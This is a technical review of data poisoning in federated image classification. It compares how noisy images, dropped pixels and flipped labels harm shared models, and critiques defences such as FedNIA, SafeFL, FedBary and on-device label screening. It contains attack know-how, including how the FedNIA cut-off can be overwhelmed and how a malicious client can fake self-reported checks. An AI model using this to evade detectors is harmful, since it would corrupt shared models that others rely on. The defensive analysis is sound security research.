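Differences in noise strength may explain part of the disagreement. Kirilenko and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 after normalisation, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 7 points when 30% of clients were noisy. If Scott and colleagues also added their noise after normalisation, it was less than a third as strong. If they added it before, the two were about equally strong, and the difference in harm must have another cause. Sun and colleagues describe their noise only as "light" or "heavy". On CIFAR-10, light noise did more than two-thirds as much damage as heavy noise, so in their experiment the harm did not depend mainly on strength.

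The share of noisy images within each client may matter more than the share across all clients. In the Glasgow experiment, when eight clients were corrupt and 60% of their images were noisy, about 48% of all images were noisy. In the test by Sun and colleagues, where noise did harm, the overall share was at most 30%. But every corrupt client in Glasgow kept at least 40% of its images clean. Sun and colleagues describe malicious clients that train on a poisoned dataset in place of their own, which suggests that all of those clients' images were noisy.

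A client with only noisy images can adapt its whole model to noise. The networks that Sun and colleagues used contain batch normalisation, which rescales their internal signals using averages over recent images. Averages computed only from noisy images may not suit clean ones, and the server then mixes those averages into the shared model.

**Redrawing the noise** is probably the most important difference. The Glasgow clients drew new noise in every round, so it could act as regularisation, whereas a model can memorise noise that a client adds once and saves. In Sun and colleagues' setup, the server picked each client in about 40 rounds, and the client went over its 500 images five times per round. Those roughly 200 passes gave the model ample opportunity to memorise any fixed noise. Sun and colleagues describe the attack as adding noise to real data "to create poisoned samples", which fits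 noise that is saved once but doesn't confirm it.

The training method may also have protected the model in Glasgow. Scott and colleagues added a term to the loss that lets the model give less weight to errors on images where its predictions are uncertain. This could reduce the influence of noisy images, but it would help less against wrong labels on clear images. They list training without this term among the things still to test.

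The two experiments also differ in how harmful they found wrong labels to be. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that label flipping by 30% of clients caused a 3.4-point drop, barely more than heavy noise did. In the Glasgow experiment, the drop was 5.1 points when only 20% of clients were corrupt, with 60% of their labels wrong. Sun and colleagues flipped the labels of specific classes only, so their malicious clients may have had fewer wrong labels, which would partly explain why noise looks almost as harmful as label flipping in their results.

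### Missing pixels

There seems to be no published measurement of how much random feature dropout harms a federated image model, though such experiments may exist under other names, such as "masked pixels". The closest substitute is salt-and-pepper noise, which also blackens some pixels. In the table above, its effect was close to that of light Gaussian noise on all four datasets.

Dropout would probably do similar harm on photographs if the client blanked the pixels once and saved the result. In the earlier calculation, dropping 30% of pixels changed a typical photograph about as much as noise of 0.3, but changed an MNIST digit much less. If the client chose new pixels on every pass, dropout might do no harm. These are predictions, and black gaps might affect a deep network differently from noise.

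### Altered features in network traffic

The evidence on feature poisoning outside images is weaker than it first appears. Nowroozi and colleagues trained a model to classify network traffic records as benign or malicious, with one of ten clients altering between 1% and 25% of its records. For feature poisoning, that client found the most informative column and replaced values in it with random ones from the same column. They judge feature poisoning harder to detect than label flipping because label flipping made accuracy collapse, which a server would notice. They did not test this by running a detector.

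The table shows the accuracy of the shared model on one of the two datasets, called CIC. Without an attack, it was 96.8%.

| Records altered | Label flipping | Feature poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 96.4% |
| 2% | 5.4% | 26.9% |
| 3% | 96.8% | 4.9% |
| 4% | 94.9% | 86.1% |
| 5% | 77.4% | below 35% |
| 7% | 12.6% | below 35% |
| 10% | 3.2% | below 35% |
| 15% | 4.5% | below 35% |
| 20% | 12.8% | 74.3% |
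| 25% | 92.0% | 96.8% |

In the journal version, Nowroozi and colleagues list only four results for feature poisoning on this dataset, at 1%, 4%, 20% and 25%. The other six come from the text of their 2024 preprint, where they call those results unsuccessful because accuracy fell too far. With those six included, feature poisoning made accuracy collapse about as often as label flipping did.

Neither column looks like the effect of poisoning. Altering 1% of one client's records changes about 0.1% of all the data, which is very unlikely to cut accuracy from 96.8% to 4.3%, especially if altering three times as many records has no effect. Accuracy was 96.8% without an attack and 3.2% with 10% of labels flipped, and these add up to exactly 100%. This would happen if 96.8% of the test records belonged to one class and the model put every record in that class in some runs and in the other class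 in the rest.

The reported losses also suggest that the model had learned very little. The clients' average loss without an attack was 0.64, compared with 0.69 for a model that always gives both classes a 50% probability. The experimenters picked the learning rate at random from a range whose highest value is about a hundred times its lowest. Differences between runs could therefore produce the jumps in the table even without an attack.

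The measure of attack success also has problems. For label flipping, Nowroozi and colleagues flip all the test labels and measure accuracy again, so the success rate is 100% minus the ordinary accuracy. They count an attack as successful only if the accuracy and the success rate are both at least 40%, which for label flipping can happen only when accuracy is between 40% and 60%. For feature poisoning, they swap typical values of the important column between the two classes in the test data. The success rate then appears to be the model's accuracy on the altered records. If so, a high rate means the model resisted the change.

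The preprint describes two clients and the journal version describes ten, yet both report identical accuracy figures for the shared model to four decimal places. The study is poor evidence that feature poisoning is effective or hard to detect.

Bi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, report much smaller effects on other security data. They trained models to detect spam text messages and malicious Android apps. When at most 5% of clients had poisoned data, accuracy fell by no more than 0.14%. Tampering with the updates of at most 1% of clients lowered accuracy on the spam task by up to 1.52%.

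### Damage that accuracy does not show

A model can keep making the same predictions while relying on different parts of an image. Riya and colleagues tested this with malicious clients that changed the colours of their training images but kept the labels correct. They used Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heatmap of the image regions that most influence a prediction. For a photo of a forest fire, the heatmap would ideally centre on the flames.

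They measured how similar the heatmaps of attacked and unattacked models were, using a score where 1 means identical, and how much the most influential pixels overlapped. The table shows the results after 50 rounds on CIFAR-10 and on Fire, a set of about 3,000 outdoor photographs for fire detection.

| Malicious clients | Heatmap similarity, CIFAR-10 | Overlap, CIFAR-10 | Unchanged predictions, CIFAR-10 | Heatmap similarity, Fire | Overlap, Fire | Unchanged predictions, Fire |
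|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 66.3% | 98.7% | 0.65 | 70.9% | 94.9% |
| 30% | 0.39 | 41.2% | 98.1% | 0.43 | 49.8% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 0.32 | 35.5% | 98.6% | 0.35 | 41.3% | 95.6% |

According to the abstract, the attack preserves accuracy above 96% on every dataset. That figure appears to refer to the share of predictions that stayed the same, which ranged from 92.1% to 98.7% in the attacked models. Even without an attack, accuracy after 50 rounds was only 70.2% on CIFAR-10 and 61.8% on CIFAR-100.

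It is also unclear which predictions Riya and colleagues compared. In one place, they describe comparing the attacked model's predictions with those of an unattacked model. If so, 98.6% unchanged predictions would mean that the attack changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Elsewhere, they describe comparing a model's predictions on original images with its predictions on recoloured ones, in which case the figure doesn't measure how much the attack reduced accuracy.

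Defences that limit the influence of unusual updates reduced the shift in the heatmaps but did not prevent it. In one test, heatmap similarity was 0.55 under plain averaging and 0.66 to 0.67 under three such defences, including the trimmed mean.

Some of the shift in heatmaps might have happened without an attack. Training involves random choices, so two honest runs can reach similar accuracy and still produce different heatmaps. The study reports a similarity of exactly 1, with no variation, when there are no malicious clients, which suggests that it compared the unattacked model with itself. Comparing two separately trained unattacked models would have shown how much heatmaps normally differ. Chance differences are unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because similarity on CIFAR-10 halved as the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 50%.

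## How can corrupted data be detected when the server never sees it?

A server cannot see its clients' images, so it has to judge them from indirect evidence. It can use the updates and models that clients send anyway, and the results of calculations that clients run on their own data and report.

| What the method examines | Who does the calculation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Distances and angles between updates | Server | Honest updates resemble one another |
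| Models' internal responses to random noise | Server | Most clients are honest |
| Models' internal responses to public data | Server | The public data are clean and cover every class |
| Models' loss on synthetic data | Server | Most clients are honest |
| Distances between datasets | Clients and server | Clients report true distances |
| Labels on the client's device | Client | The client runs the check, and most of its labels are correct |

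The four methods that run entirely on the server need each client's separate update or model, so they do not work with ordinary secure aggregation.

### Comparing updates

One approach looks for updates that differ from the rest in size or direction. *STAR-FL* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind:

1. The server takes the part of each update that changes the network's last layer, which turns internal features into class scores.
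2. It reduces each of these long lists of numbers to just two with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the clients' updates differ most.
3. It sorts the resulting points into two groups with k-means, a method that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.
4. It measures how far each client's update lies from the centre of its group.

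The smaller group may consist of honest clients, so the server cannot discard it just because it is smaller. *STAR-FL* reports that malicious updates resemble one another more closely than honest ones. That makes sense when all attackers push the model towards the same mistake. Clients that add random noise to their images have no common target, so there is less reason to expect their updates to be similar.

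A detector tuned to tampered updates can miss corrupted data because corrupted data changes the update much less than tampering does. In the earlier two-pixel example, training on noisy pixels moved the honest update by about 0.03 on average, while reversing the update's sign and doubling its size moved it by 0.54. If honest updates also vary from client to client with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, the noisy client falls well within the normal range, while the sign-flipping client falls far outside it.

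PCA can make the noisy clients even harder to detect because it keeps only the directions with the most variance. If a share $q$ of clients is shifted by a distance $\delta$, the shift adds $q(1-q)\delta^2$ to the variance in that direction. With 20% malicious clients, noisy pixels add about 0.0001 and sign flipping adds 0.046, compared with 0.01 from ordinary differences between clients. In a large model, PCA would probably keep the effect of sign flipping and discard the effect of the noise.

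Wrong labels can escape in a similar way. *AntiFLipper* (2025), a defence against label flipping, notes that flipped labels can produce updates of ordinary size, so limiting update size does not stop them.

Many tests of defences would not reveal a weakness against noisy images. *FLAegis* (2025) uses label flipping as its only data attack, alongside several kinds of update tampering. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* tests label flipping, sign flipping and "Gaussian noise injection", but it adds the noise to the updates rather than the images.

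### Feeding random noise to clients' models

Two updates of the same size can have very different effects on a model. FedNIA, the defence by Hallaji and colleagues, measures the effect instead of the size:

1. In each round, the server generates 100 inputs of pure Gaussian noise.
2. It runs them through the shared model and through every client's model, records the activations (the outputs of the networks' internal units), and averages them over the 100 inputs.
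3. It trains an autoencoder on the shared model's averaged activations. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and it usually does this badly for inputs unlike its training data.
4. It passes each client's activations through the autoencoder and measures the reconstruction error.
5. It excludes every client whose error is more than two standard deviations above the average for all clients.

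For a small update $\Delta$, the change in the average activations $\phi$ is approximately

$$\phi(w+\Delta) - \phi(w) \approx J\,\Delta$$

where $w$ is the shared model and $J$ records how strongly each parameter affects each activation. A large change to a parameter that hardly affects the activations therefore counts for little.

Hallaji and colleagues tested FedNIA with 50 clients, of which 2% to 20% were malicious. They split data from Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMNIST (grayscale handwritten characters) unevenly among the clients. The attacks were altered images with correct labels, random and targeted label flips, and backdoors. Malicious clients corrupted all their examples in the tests of altered images and random label flips.

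This evaluation is one of the few to include altered images, but Hallaji and colleagues do not say what kind of alteration they used or how strong it was. They did not test missing pixels. They report that FedNIA produced more accurate models than the other defences, although on EMNIST the gap was smaller for altered images than for other attacks.

The final model's accuracy is also a poor measure of whether FedNIA found the clients with altered images. Noisy images sometimes do almost no harm, so a defence that misses every noisy client can still produce an accurate model. Hallaji and colleagues measured missed detections and false alarms when they varied the cut-off, but did not break these down by attack.

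The cut-off has a limit that they do not discuss. Suppose honest clients have an error of 1 and malicious clients an error of 3:

| Malicious clients out of 50 | Average error | Standard deviation | Cut-off | Malicious clients excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0 |

With ten malicious clients, their own errors raise the cut-off to 3.0, and none of them exceeds it. This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which Hallaji and colleagues cite in support of their cut-off. In any set of numbers, at most a share $1/(1+\lambda^2)$ can lie $\lambda$ or more standard deviations above the average. For $\lambda = 2$, that is 20%, so FedNIA cannot exclude all ten malicious clients in the same round, however abnormal they are. Hallaji and colleagues assume only that most clients are honest, but at this setting more than 80% must be honest for the method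 to exclude all the malicious ones at once. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 raises the limit to 50% but also excludes more honest clients.

Random noise might be a good probe for finding clients with noisy images, since their models have adapted to noise and could respond to it differently from models trained on clean images. This is a guess, because the experiments do not compare noise with other probes.

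### Running public data through clients' models

If the server has a clean public dataset for the same task, it can learn what normal activations look like without relying on the clients. Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, propose the following method:

1. The server splits the public data into two parts and trains a reference model on one of them.
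2. It runs that part through the reference model again and makes a record for each example. The record contains the example itself, the activations of the last hidden layer, and the probability that the model gives to the correct class.
3. It trains a one-class support vector machine on these records. This is a method that draws a boundary around normal data without needing any examples of attacks.
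4. It loads each client's parameters into the reference model, runs the other part of the public data through it, and counts the share of records that fall outside the boundary.
5. It excludes clients whose share is above a cut-off.

The server sets the cut-off from the reference model's results. On one dataset, 20% of the reference model's records from the second part of the public data fell outside the boundary. This share differed by 10 percentage points from the share for the first part. The server added that difference to the 20% to get a cut-off of 30%.

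Raza and colleagues tested this on heartbeat recordings in five classes and on motion-sensor data covering 14 activities, such as walking and typing on a laptop. One of the three clients was malicious. The table shows the percentage of abnormal records for the malicious client.

| Attack | Activities (cut-off 30%) | Heartbeats (cut-off 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy inputs, correct labels | 91.0 | 100 |
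| Noisy inputs, random labels | 94.5 | 100 |
| Random labels | 100 | 100 |
| Labels swapped between classes | 81.2 | 47.7 |
| Parameter noise | 90.1 | 96.1 |
| Sign flipping | 100 | 100 |

The two honest clients scored between 10% and 23.5% on activities and between 9.7% and 22.1% on heartbeats, so the method classified every client correctly. Noisy inputs were about as easy to detect as tampered updates, whereas noisy images in the FedCRF experiment produced only a weak signal.

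The strength of the noise may explain the difference. Raza and colleagues describe it only as "enough to manipulate the global model", which suggests they chose noise strong enough to do obvious damage. They also warn that a fixed cut-off will miss small amounts of poison. They did not test missing features or images, and their experiment had only two honest clients, too few to learn much about how much honest clients vary.

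It is also unclear how the detector recognized the attacks. Each record includes the probability of the correct class, so the detector may have relied on the damaged model's wrong answers rather than anything unusual in its activations.

The method compares each client with public data rather than with other clients, so in principle it does not need most clients to be honest. But the public data must stay representative. Raza and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for rare diseases or fast-changing viruses, where new kinds of examples keep appearing. They assume attackers know exactly how the detector works, but they tested no attacks that try to evade it.

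### Measuring loss on synthetic data

A server without public data can try to create its own test examples. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, do this by working backwards from how the shared model changes during training. Their method, SafeFL, has four steps:

1. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server groups the clients' models with k-means, averages only the largest group, and stores the resulting shared model.
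2. It creates 100 synthetic examples. It then picks one of the stored models, trains it on these examples for 15 steps, and compares the result with the model stored 15 rounds later.
3. It adjusts the pixels and labels of the synthetic examples to bring the two models closer together, and repeats this thousands of times with different stored models.
4. In each later round, it measures the loss of every client's model on the synthetic examples.

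In symbols, the server looks for images $X$ and labels $Y$ that minimise

$$\lVert \hat{w}(X, Y) - w_{t+15} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{w}(X, Y)$ is the model that results from training $w_t$ on the synthetic examples. These examples need not look like real photographs. They only have to produce a higher loss for malicious models than for honest ones.

SafeFL has two versions. SafeFL-ML keeps the clients whose loss is at or below the median. SafeFL-CL groups the clients by loss and keeps the largest group.

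Dou and colleagues tested both on MNIST, FEMNIST and three sets of colour photographs, with 100 to 400 clients, 30% of them malicious. In the main tests, SafeFL-CL classified 94% to 100% of clients correctly. Most of the attacks were tampered updates or backdoors. The researchers tested label flipping only on CIFAR-10, where SafeFL-CL made no mistakes. They did not test random noise or missing pixels.

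The published results for SafeFL-ML cannot come from the rule that Dou and colleagues describe, which by their own account marks half the clients as suspicious in every round. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious, the rule wrongly marks at least 20 honest ones, so its detection accuracy can be at most 80%. The published figures range from 87% to 100%. With no malicious clients, accuracy can be at most 50%, but the published figures are 92% or more.

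The columns for false positives and false negatives also appear to be swapped. One rival detector is listed with an accuracy of 70%, a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero. A detector with those error rates would flag every client and be right about only 30% of them, whereas one that flagged no clients would be right about 70%. These errors do not show that SafeFL-CL fails, but they are a reason to be cautious about its near-perfect scores.

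SafeFL might well miss noisy images. In the first rounds it compares whole models, so clients whose models look ordinary can influence the synthetic data. Later it checks for a high loss, but a model trained on noisy images with correct labels may still have a low one.

### Measuring distances between datasets

Other methods compare the data before training. *Data Valuation and Detections in Federated Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced FedBary, a method for deciding how valuable each client's data are. The standard approach compares models trained with and without each client, which requires up to $2^N$ combinations for $N$ clients, or about a million for 20. FedBary instead uses the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one dataset into another.

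For example, if each image is a single pixel, a client might have two images with brightness 0.2 and 0.6, and the server two with brightness 0.3 and 0.8. Matching them with the least movement takes 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.8, so the average movement is 0.15.

Calculating this distance normally requires one party to have both datasets. FedBary avoids that by placing an artificial dataset between them. If the artificial dataset contains the values 0.25 and 0.7, it is 0.075 from both the client's data and the server's, which adds up to the correct distance of 0.15. The client and server each calculate the distance from their own data to the artificial dataset, and they adjust that dataset over several rounds until the sum is as small as possible. If the server has no data, it uses a barycentre, which is an artificial dataset with the smallest total distance to all the clients' data.

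According to Scott and colleagues, corrupted features are easy to detect with FedBary, but corrupted labels are hard. Loss is better for detecting wrong labels than corrupted features.

FedBary's distance measure helps to explain this. Noise changes every pixel. Two unrelated colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, are about 19.6 apart when all 3,072 values count equally. Adding unclipped noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to one of them raises the distance to about 25.7.

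Labels enter the calculation less directly. FedBary replaces each label $y$ with a summary of the images that carry it, so an example becomes

$$(x,\; m_y,\; \Sigma_y^{1/2})$$

where $m_y$ is the average of the client's images with that label and $\Sigma_y$ is their covariance. The name of the class does not appear. If a client calls all its dogs "cat" and all its cats "dog", each dog photo is still paired with the average dog, and the distance does not change at all. Random label flips do change the distance, because they mix the classes and pull their averages together, but they leave every pixel as it was.

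Missing pixels should also increase the distance, at least in photographs, since dropping 30% of pixels changes a photograph about as much as noise of 0.3 does. *Private Wasserstein Distance* (2024) used a related method to look for noisy features in CIFAR-10 and in Adult, a table of census records. It reports better detection than other data valuation methods, even though they had access to the raw data. This is evidence that distances can reveal noisy images, but not that they can catch an attacker, who could lie about the distance.

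### Screening labels on the client's device

The client is the only participant that can look at its images directly. Ovi and Gangopadhyay (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, use this to remove wrong labels before training:

1. The client divides its data into several parts, for example five.
2. It trains five copies of the model, each on four of the parts, and uses each copy to predict the classes of the images in the part left out. Every image then has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
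3. For each class $j$, it calculates a threshold $t_j$, the average probability that the models give to class $j$ for images labelled $j$.
4. If an image has a different label but its probability for class $j$ is at least $t_j$, the client treats it as mislabelled and leaves it out of training.

If images labelled "cat" have an average predicted probability of 0.8 for that class, an image labelled "dog" with a predicted probability of 0.85 for "cat" is probably a mislabelled cat.

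In tests with 15 clients, this screening detected mislabelled images with 88% accuracy on MNIST and 86% on Fashion-MNIST, with about 5% false positives. On two sets of audio recordings, the accuracy was 93% and 90%. Ovi and Gangopadhyay also measured the damage from label flipping on CIFAR-10 but give no screening results for it, so the screening results for images are all on grayscale data.

The method stops working when more than about 35% of a client's labels are wrong, because the models then learn the wrong labels too.

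Ovi and Gangopadhyay do not test noisy inputs, and this method is not designed to find them. A noisy dog photo labelled "dog" still has the correct label, so the client would remove it only if the noise made the models confidently classify it as something else.

A second proposed method is meant to detect clients with too many wrong labels. Each client runs its images through its model, reduces the activations of the second-to-last layer to a few numbers per image, and sends these to the server with the labels. The server checks whether each class falls in the same position for every client.

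In a demonstration on MNIST, Ovi and Gangopadhyay plotted the classes for two honest and two malicious clients. One malicious client had swapped the labels 0 and 1, and the positions of those two classes were swapped in the plots. The other had labelled pictures of vehicles as digits, and all its classes were out of place. Ovi and Gangopadhyay do not report a detection rate. In a separate test with 25 clients, five of them malicious, the shared model failed to converge within 75 rounds. Without those five, it converged in 25 rounds on IID data and 40 on non-IID data.

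The positions are comparable only if all clients reduce their activations the same way. If each client runs PCA on its own data, as the description suggests, even honest clients can have different axes. Ovi and Gangopadhyay say that sending these numbers reveals nothing about the private data, but the server can count a client's examples of each class from the labels alone.

### What a malicious client can fake

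A client that controls its own software can skip the label screening, train on the wrong labels, and report that its data are clean. In Ovi and Gangopadhyay's system, each client may send the server a "health score" for its labels, but the client calculates that score itself. The client also calculates the activations used in their second method, so it could send activations from clean images or pair the real activations with the correct labels.

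FedBary has the same weakness. Each client computes and sends its half of the distance, and the method's formal description assumes that all clients are benign. In *AntiFLipper*, clients test the shared model on their own data, and the server treats a client as suspicious if its reported accuracy is lower than expected for its mix of classes. A malicious client can report a higher accuracy, but the server also checks the direction of its update, which is harder to fake.

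Even the entropy and loss scores in the Glasgow experiments come from the clients. Scott and colleagues calculated them on each client's own data and sent the server only summary figures. The detection rates therefore apply to clients that have bad data but report these figures honestly.

On-device screening is useful for the many clients that have corrupted data but no reason to lie about it, such as a hospital with a faulty scanner or a phone owner whose photo library someone else has filled with bad pictures. It also helps against an attacker who can change only the data, because that attacker cannot switch off the checks.

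A system could also require clients to prove that they ran the checks correctly, using the kind of verification that Farhadkhani and colleagues discuss for training. That would stop a client from making up its results, but the check would still have to recognise the corruption. For example, a client with noisy photographs and correct labels could run Ovi and Gangopadhyay's screening correctly and still keep most of its noisy images.

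## Is poisoned data easier to detect in colour images than in grayscale ones?

No published experiment seems to have compared how well a federated server detects the same corruption in colour and grayscale images. Experiments that use both types of image also vary the subject, the difficulty of the task and often the network, so they don't isolate the effect of colour. Someone who can look at the images has at least as much evidence of corruption in the colour version of a picture as in the grayscale version, and considerably more if the noise is faint and differs between the red, green and blue channels, but a federated server can't look at the images.

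### Why colour could help

Corruption that treats each channel separately disturbs both the similarity between neighbouring pixels and the relationship between channels, so a detector can look for both at once. Take two neighbouring pixels, subtract green from red in each, and then subtract one result from the other:

$$D = (R_1 - G_1) - (R_2 - G_2)$$

In a clean photograph, $D$ is nearly always close to zero. In the earlier worked example, its variance is 0.00125 if colour differences are as smooth as brightness. Separate noise in each channel adds $4s^2$ to this variance. At $s = 0.3$ that is 0.36, so the variance becomes 289 times as large.

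A grayscale detector can also combine four values by adding two diagonally opposite pixels in a 2 × 2 block and subtracting the other two. If diagonal neighbours have a correlation of 0.93, noise of 0.3 raises the variance of the result 49-fold. The table shows the calculated increases for four corruptions. The grayscale increases are the same whether or not the colour channels share the noise or the gaps.

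| Corruption | Grayscale, 2 × 2 block | Colour, $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.3, separate for each channel | 49 | 289 |
| Noise of 0.3, shared by all channels | 49 | 1 |
| Dropping 30% of single channel values | 35 | 210 |
| Dropping 30% of whole pixels | 35 | 4.7 |

Colour differences are therefore a poor guide when the channels share the same corruption, but a detector with a colour image can also convert it to grayscale and check the brightness. Heavy noise raises the grayscale measure 49-fold, which is so obvious that colour is hardly needed. Colour is more useful for faint noise, because $D$ doubles at a noise strength of 0.018, while the grayscale measure doubles only at 0.043.

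Researchers already use the relationship between colour channels to detect edited photographs. *TMFNet* (2024) describes a network that identifies the sequence of edits applied to a colour image. The paper reports that different edits change the correlation between channels in different ways, and it cites earlier work in which edited regions stood out more in colour images than in grayscale ones. Noise shared across channels slightly raises the correlation, and multiplying a whole channel by a constant leaves it unchanged unless values are clipped, so the paper's claim that editing inevitably breaks the correlation to some extent is too strong.

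Steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, is a closer parallel to detecting faint noise, because hiding a message usually changes pixel values very little. *Universal Deep Network for Steganalysis of Color Image based on Channel Representation* (2021) reports that detectors designed for grayscale images were not very effective on colour ones. Its own network did better by processing the colour channels separately at first instead of adding their results. So colour images contain extra evidence, but a detector designed for grayscale may not use it.

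Image classifiers also learn to respond to colour during ordinary training. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) examined VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained on about 1.2 million photographs. For each unit, they averaged the image patches that activated it most and measured how strongly coloured the average was. About 40% of units were colour selective in the first layer, 30% in the second, and around 20% in deeper layers.

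Removing the colour from test images raised the network's error rate from 27.5% to 51.1%. This network relied heavily on colour, but the task requires it less than this increase suggests, because the network had trained only on colour images.

In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) made a fairer comparison by training the same type of network on colour and grayscale versions of CIFAR-10. Accuracy was generally higher in colour. They also looked for "opponent" units, which respond more strongly to some hues than to a black image, and less strongly to others. Most of these units also responded above that baseline to some striped patterns and below it to others.

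A unit with both properties can compute something like $D$, so separate noise should disturb it strongly. This is the best argument that the early layers of a colour network respond to corruption in a way that those of a grayscale network cannot. But neither study added noise to the training images, so neither shows how such noise affects a model update.

### Flat backgrounds and varied clients

Noise is easier to detect in a grayscale digit than in a colour photograph, even though the digit has no colour to check. Background pixels in a clean MNIST image all have exactly the same value, so any noise that survives rounding is immediately visible. In a photograph, the detector has to distinguish noise from textures such as grass, fur and gravel.

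Dropout, by contrast, is easier to detect in a colour photograph than in an MNIST digit. Suppose a detector counts black pixels. In the earlier MNIST example, dropping 30% of pixels raises the share of black ones from 85% to 89%. Honest images may well differ by more than that, since an 8 usually has more ink than a 1. A better detector could search the digits for isolated holes, but it would have only about 36 changed pixels to find. In a photograph with almost no pure black, the same dropout raises the share of black pixels from near zero to 30%.

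MNIST's black background would make noise easier to detect than in CIFAR-10, and dropout harder. Someone who compared the two datasets might therefore mistake the effect of the background for an effect of colour.

Honest clients' images can also differ in colour. One phone may take orange-tinted pictures under indoor lighting while another takes bluish ones outdoors, and converting the pictures to grayscale removes much of that difference. If the tint affects the updates, those from honest clients vary more, which makes an attacker's harder to pick out.

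This can cancel the benefit of a stronger signal. Suppose each client's suspicion score follows a bell curve, and corruption raises the average score by $\delta$. If the scores of honest and malicious clients both have standard deviation $\tau$, the detection AUC is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\tau\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With grayscale images, let $\delta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, which gives an AUC of 0.92. If colour raises $\delta$ to 1.5 but also doubles $\tau$ to 1, the AUC falls to 0.86. These numbers are invented, and there seem to be no measurements of how much colour changes either quantity in a real federation.

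### What reaches the model update

A colour-sensitive filter may respond strongly to a noisy image, but the server receives only the change that training on many such images made to the filter.

The earlier formula for how noise shrinks a linear model's weights illustrates that change. For a single colour pixel in the worked example, noise of 0.3 in each channel shrinks the weight on brightness to 66% of its noise-free value, and the weight on the difference between red and green to only 6%. A client with noisy colour photographs would therefore push the model to ignore small-scale colour differences, and its update might move colour-sensitive filters towards zero.

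Grayscale images should leave a similar trace. In the same calculation, the weight on the brightness difference between two neighbouring pixels shrinks to 3%. A server could look for lost texture without using colour, although colour gives it something else to check.

Most detectors would be largely insensitive to either trace. In the CIFAR-10 network that Sun and colleagues used in their 2024 study of model consistency, the first layer has 32 filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three channels, for a total of 864 weights. That is 0.3% of the roughly 287,000 weights in the convolutional layers. A detector that measures the distance between whole updates would barely register a change confined to the first layer, and *STAR-FL*, which examines only the last layer, would miss it.

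The type of first layer may matter more than colour. In a fully connected network, every pixel has its own weights. The corner pixels of MNIST images are black, with value zero, so training on them leaves their weights unchanged. Honest clients' updates therefore contain zeros at those positions, unless the experimenters shift the pixel values or use weight decay. Noise makes the corner pixels nonzero, so a noisy client's update has nonzero values where honest clients' updates have zeros.

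A convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole image, so no weight belongs only to a corner and this clue disappears. Hallaji and colleagues used a fully connected network for EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST but the convolutional ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. FedNIA's random test inputs also have nonzero pixels in the corners, which could make it unusually good at finding noisy clients when images have black borders. Hallaji and colleagues do not report separate detection rates for altered images, so their results cannot confirm this.

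### Noise detection on grayscale clothing images

The most detailed measurements of noise detection through updates come from the 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, but only for grayscale images. They report accuracy under attack for five datasets, three of them in colour, and detection counts for Fashion-MNIST alone. Their defence, called MCD, works as follows:

1. For 80 rounds, the server uses PCA to reduce each model it receives to a point with two coordinates, and stores the points.
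2. For each client, it calculates the average position of these points, $c_i$, and their average distance from that position, $d_i$.
3. It gets reference values, $c_0$ and $d_0$, from a client it trusts completely and from others that resemble it. The server can act as the trusted client by training a model itself.
4. It gives each client a score and flags those whose score exceeds a chosen multiple of the median.

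The score is

$$h_i = \lambda_1\,\frac{\lVert c_i - c_0\rVert}{d_0} + \lambda_2\,\lvert d_i - d_0\rvert$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each part. A client can look suspicious because its models are in an unusual place, or because they vary by an unusual amount from round to round.

Sun and colleagues tested MCD on 20 clients with IID data, with the server picking five per round. They compared it with two simpler detectors that reduce the models to two dimensions and look for outliers. One uses PCA and the other uses UMAP, which is designed to keep similar models close together. The table shows the average percentage of malicious clients detected over ten runs, with six of the 20 clients malicious. VagueGAN is the team's own generative attack, mentioned earlier.

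| Detector | Light noise | Heavy noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | Label flipping | VagueGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 93 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 97 |
| PCA | 70 | 85 | 88 | 88 | 15 |
| UMAP | 48 | 62 | 68 | 55 | 12 |

Noisy images can be clearly detectable from model updates even when they are grayscale. In one run with four malicious clients, heavy noise gave those clients MCD scores between 24 and 47, while no honest client scored above 2. Under label flipping, the malicious clients scored only 8 to 9, and the highest honest score was about 4. However, the label attack changed only one of the ten classes, while the noise affected every image.

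These results are better than expected from the earlier two-pixel calculation, in which PCA seemed likely to discard the effect of noise. Honest clients with IID data resemble each other closely, which makes small differences easier to see. The server also had 80 rounds to collect evidence.

The detection figures count only malicious clients, so they don't show how many honest ones each method flagged by mistake. Another table in the study lists PCA as able to counter label flipping but not salt-and-pepper noise, although PCA caught 88% of malicious clients in both cases.

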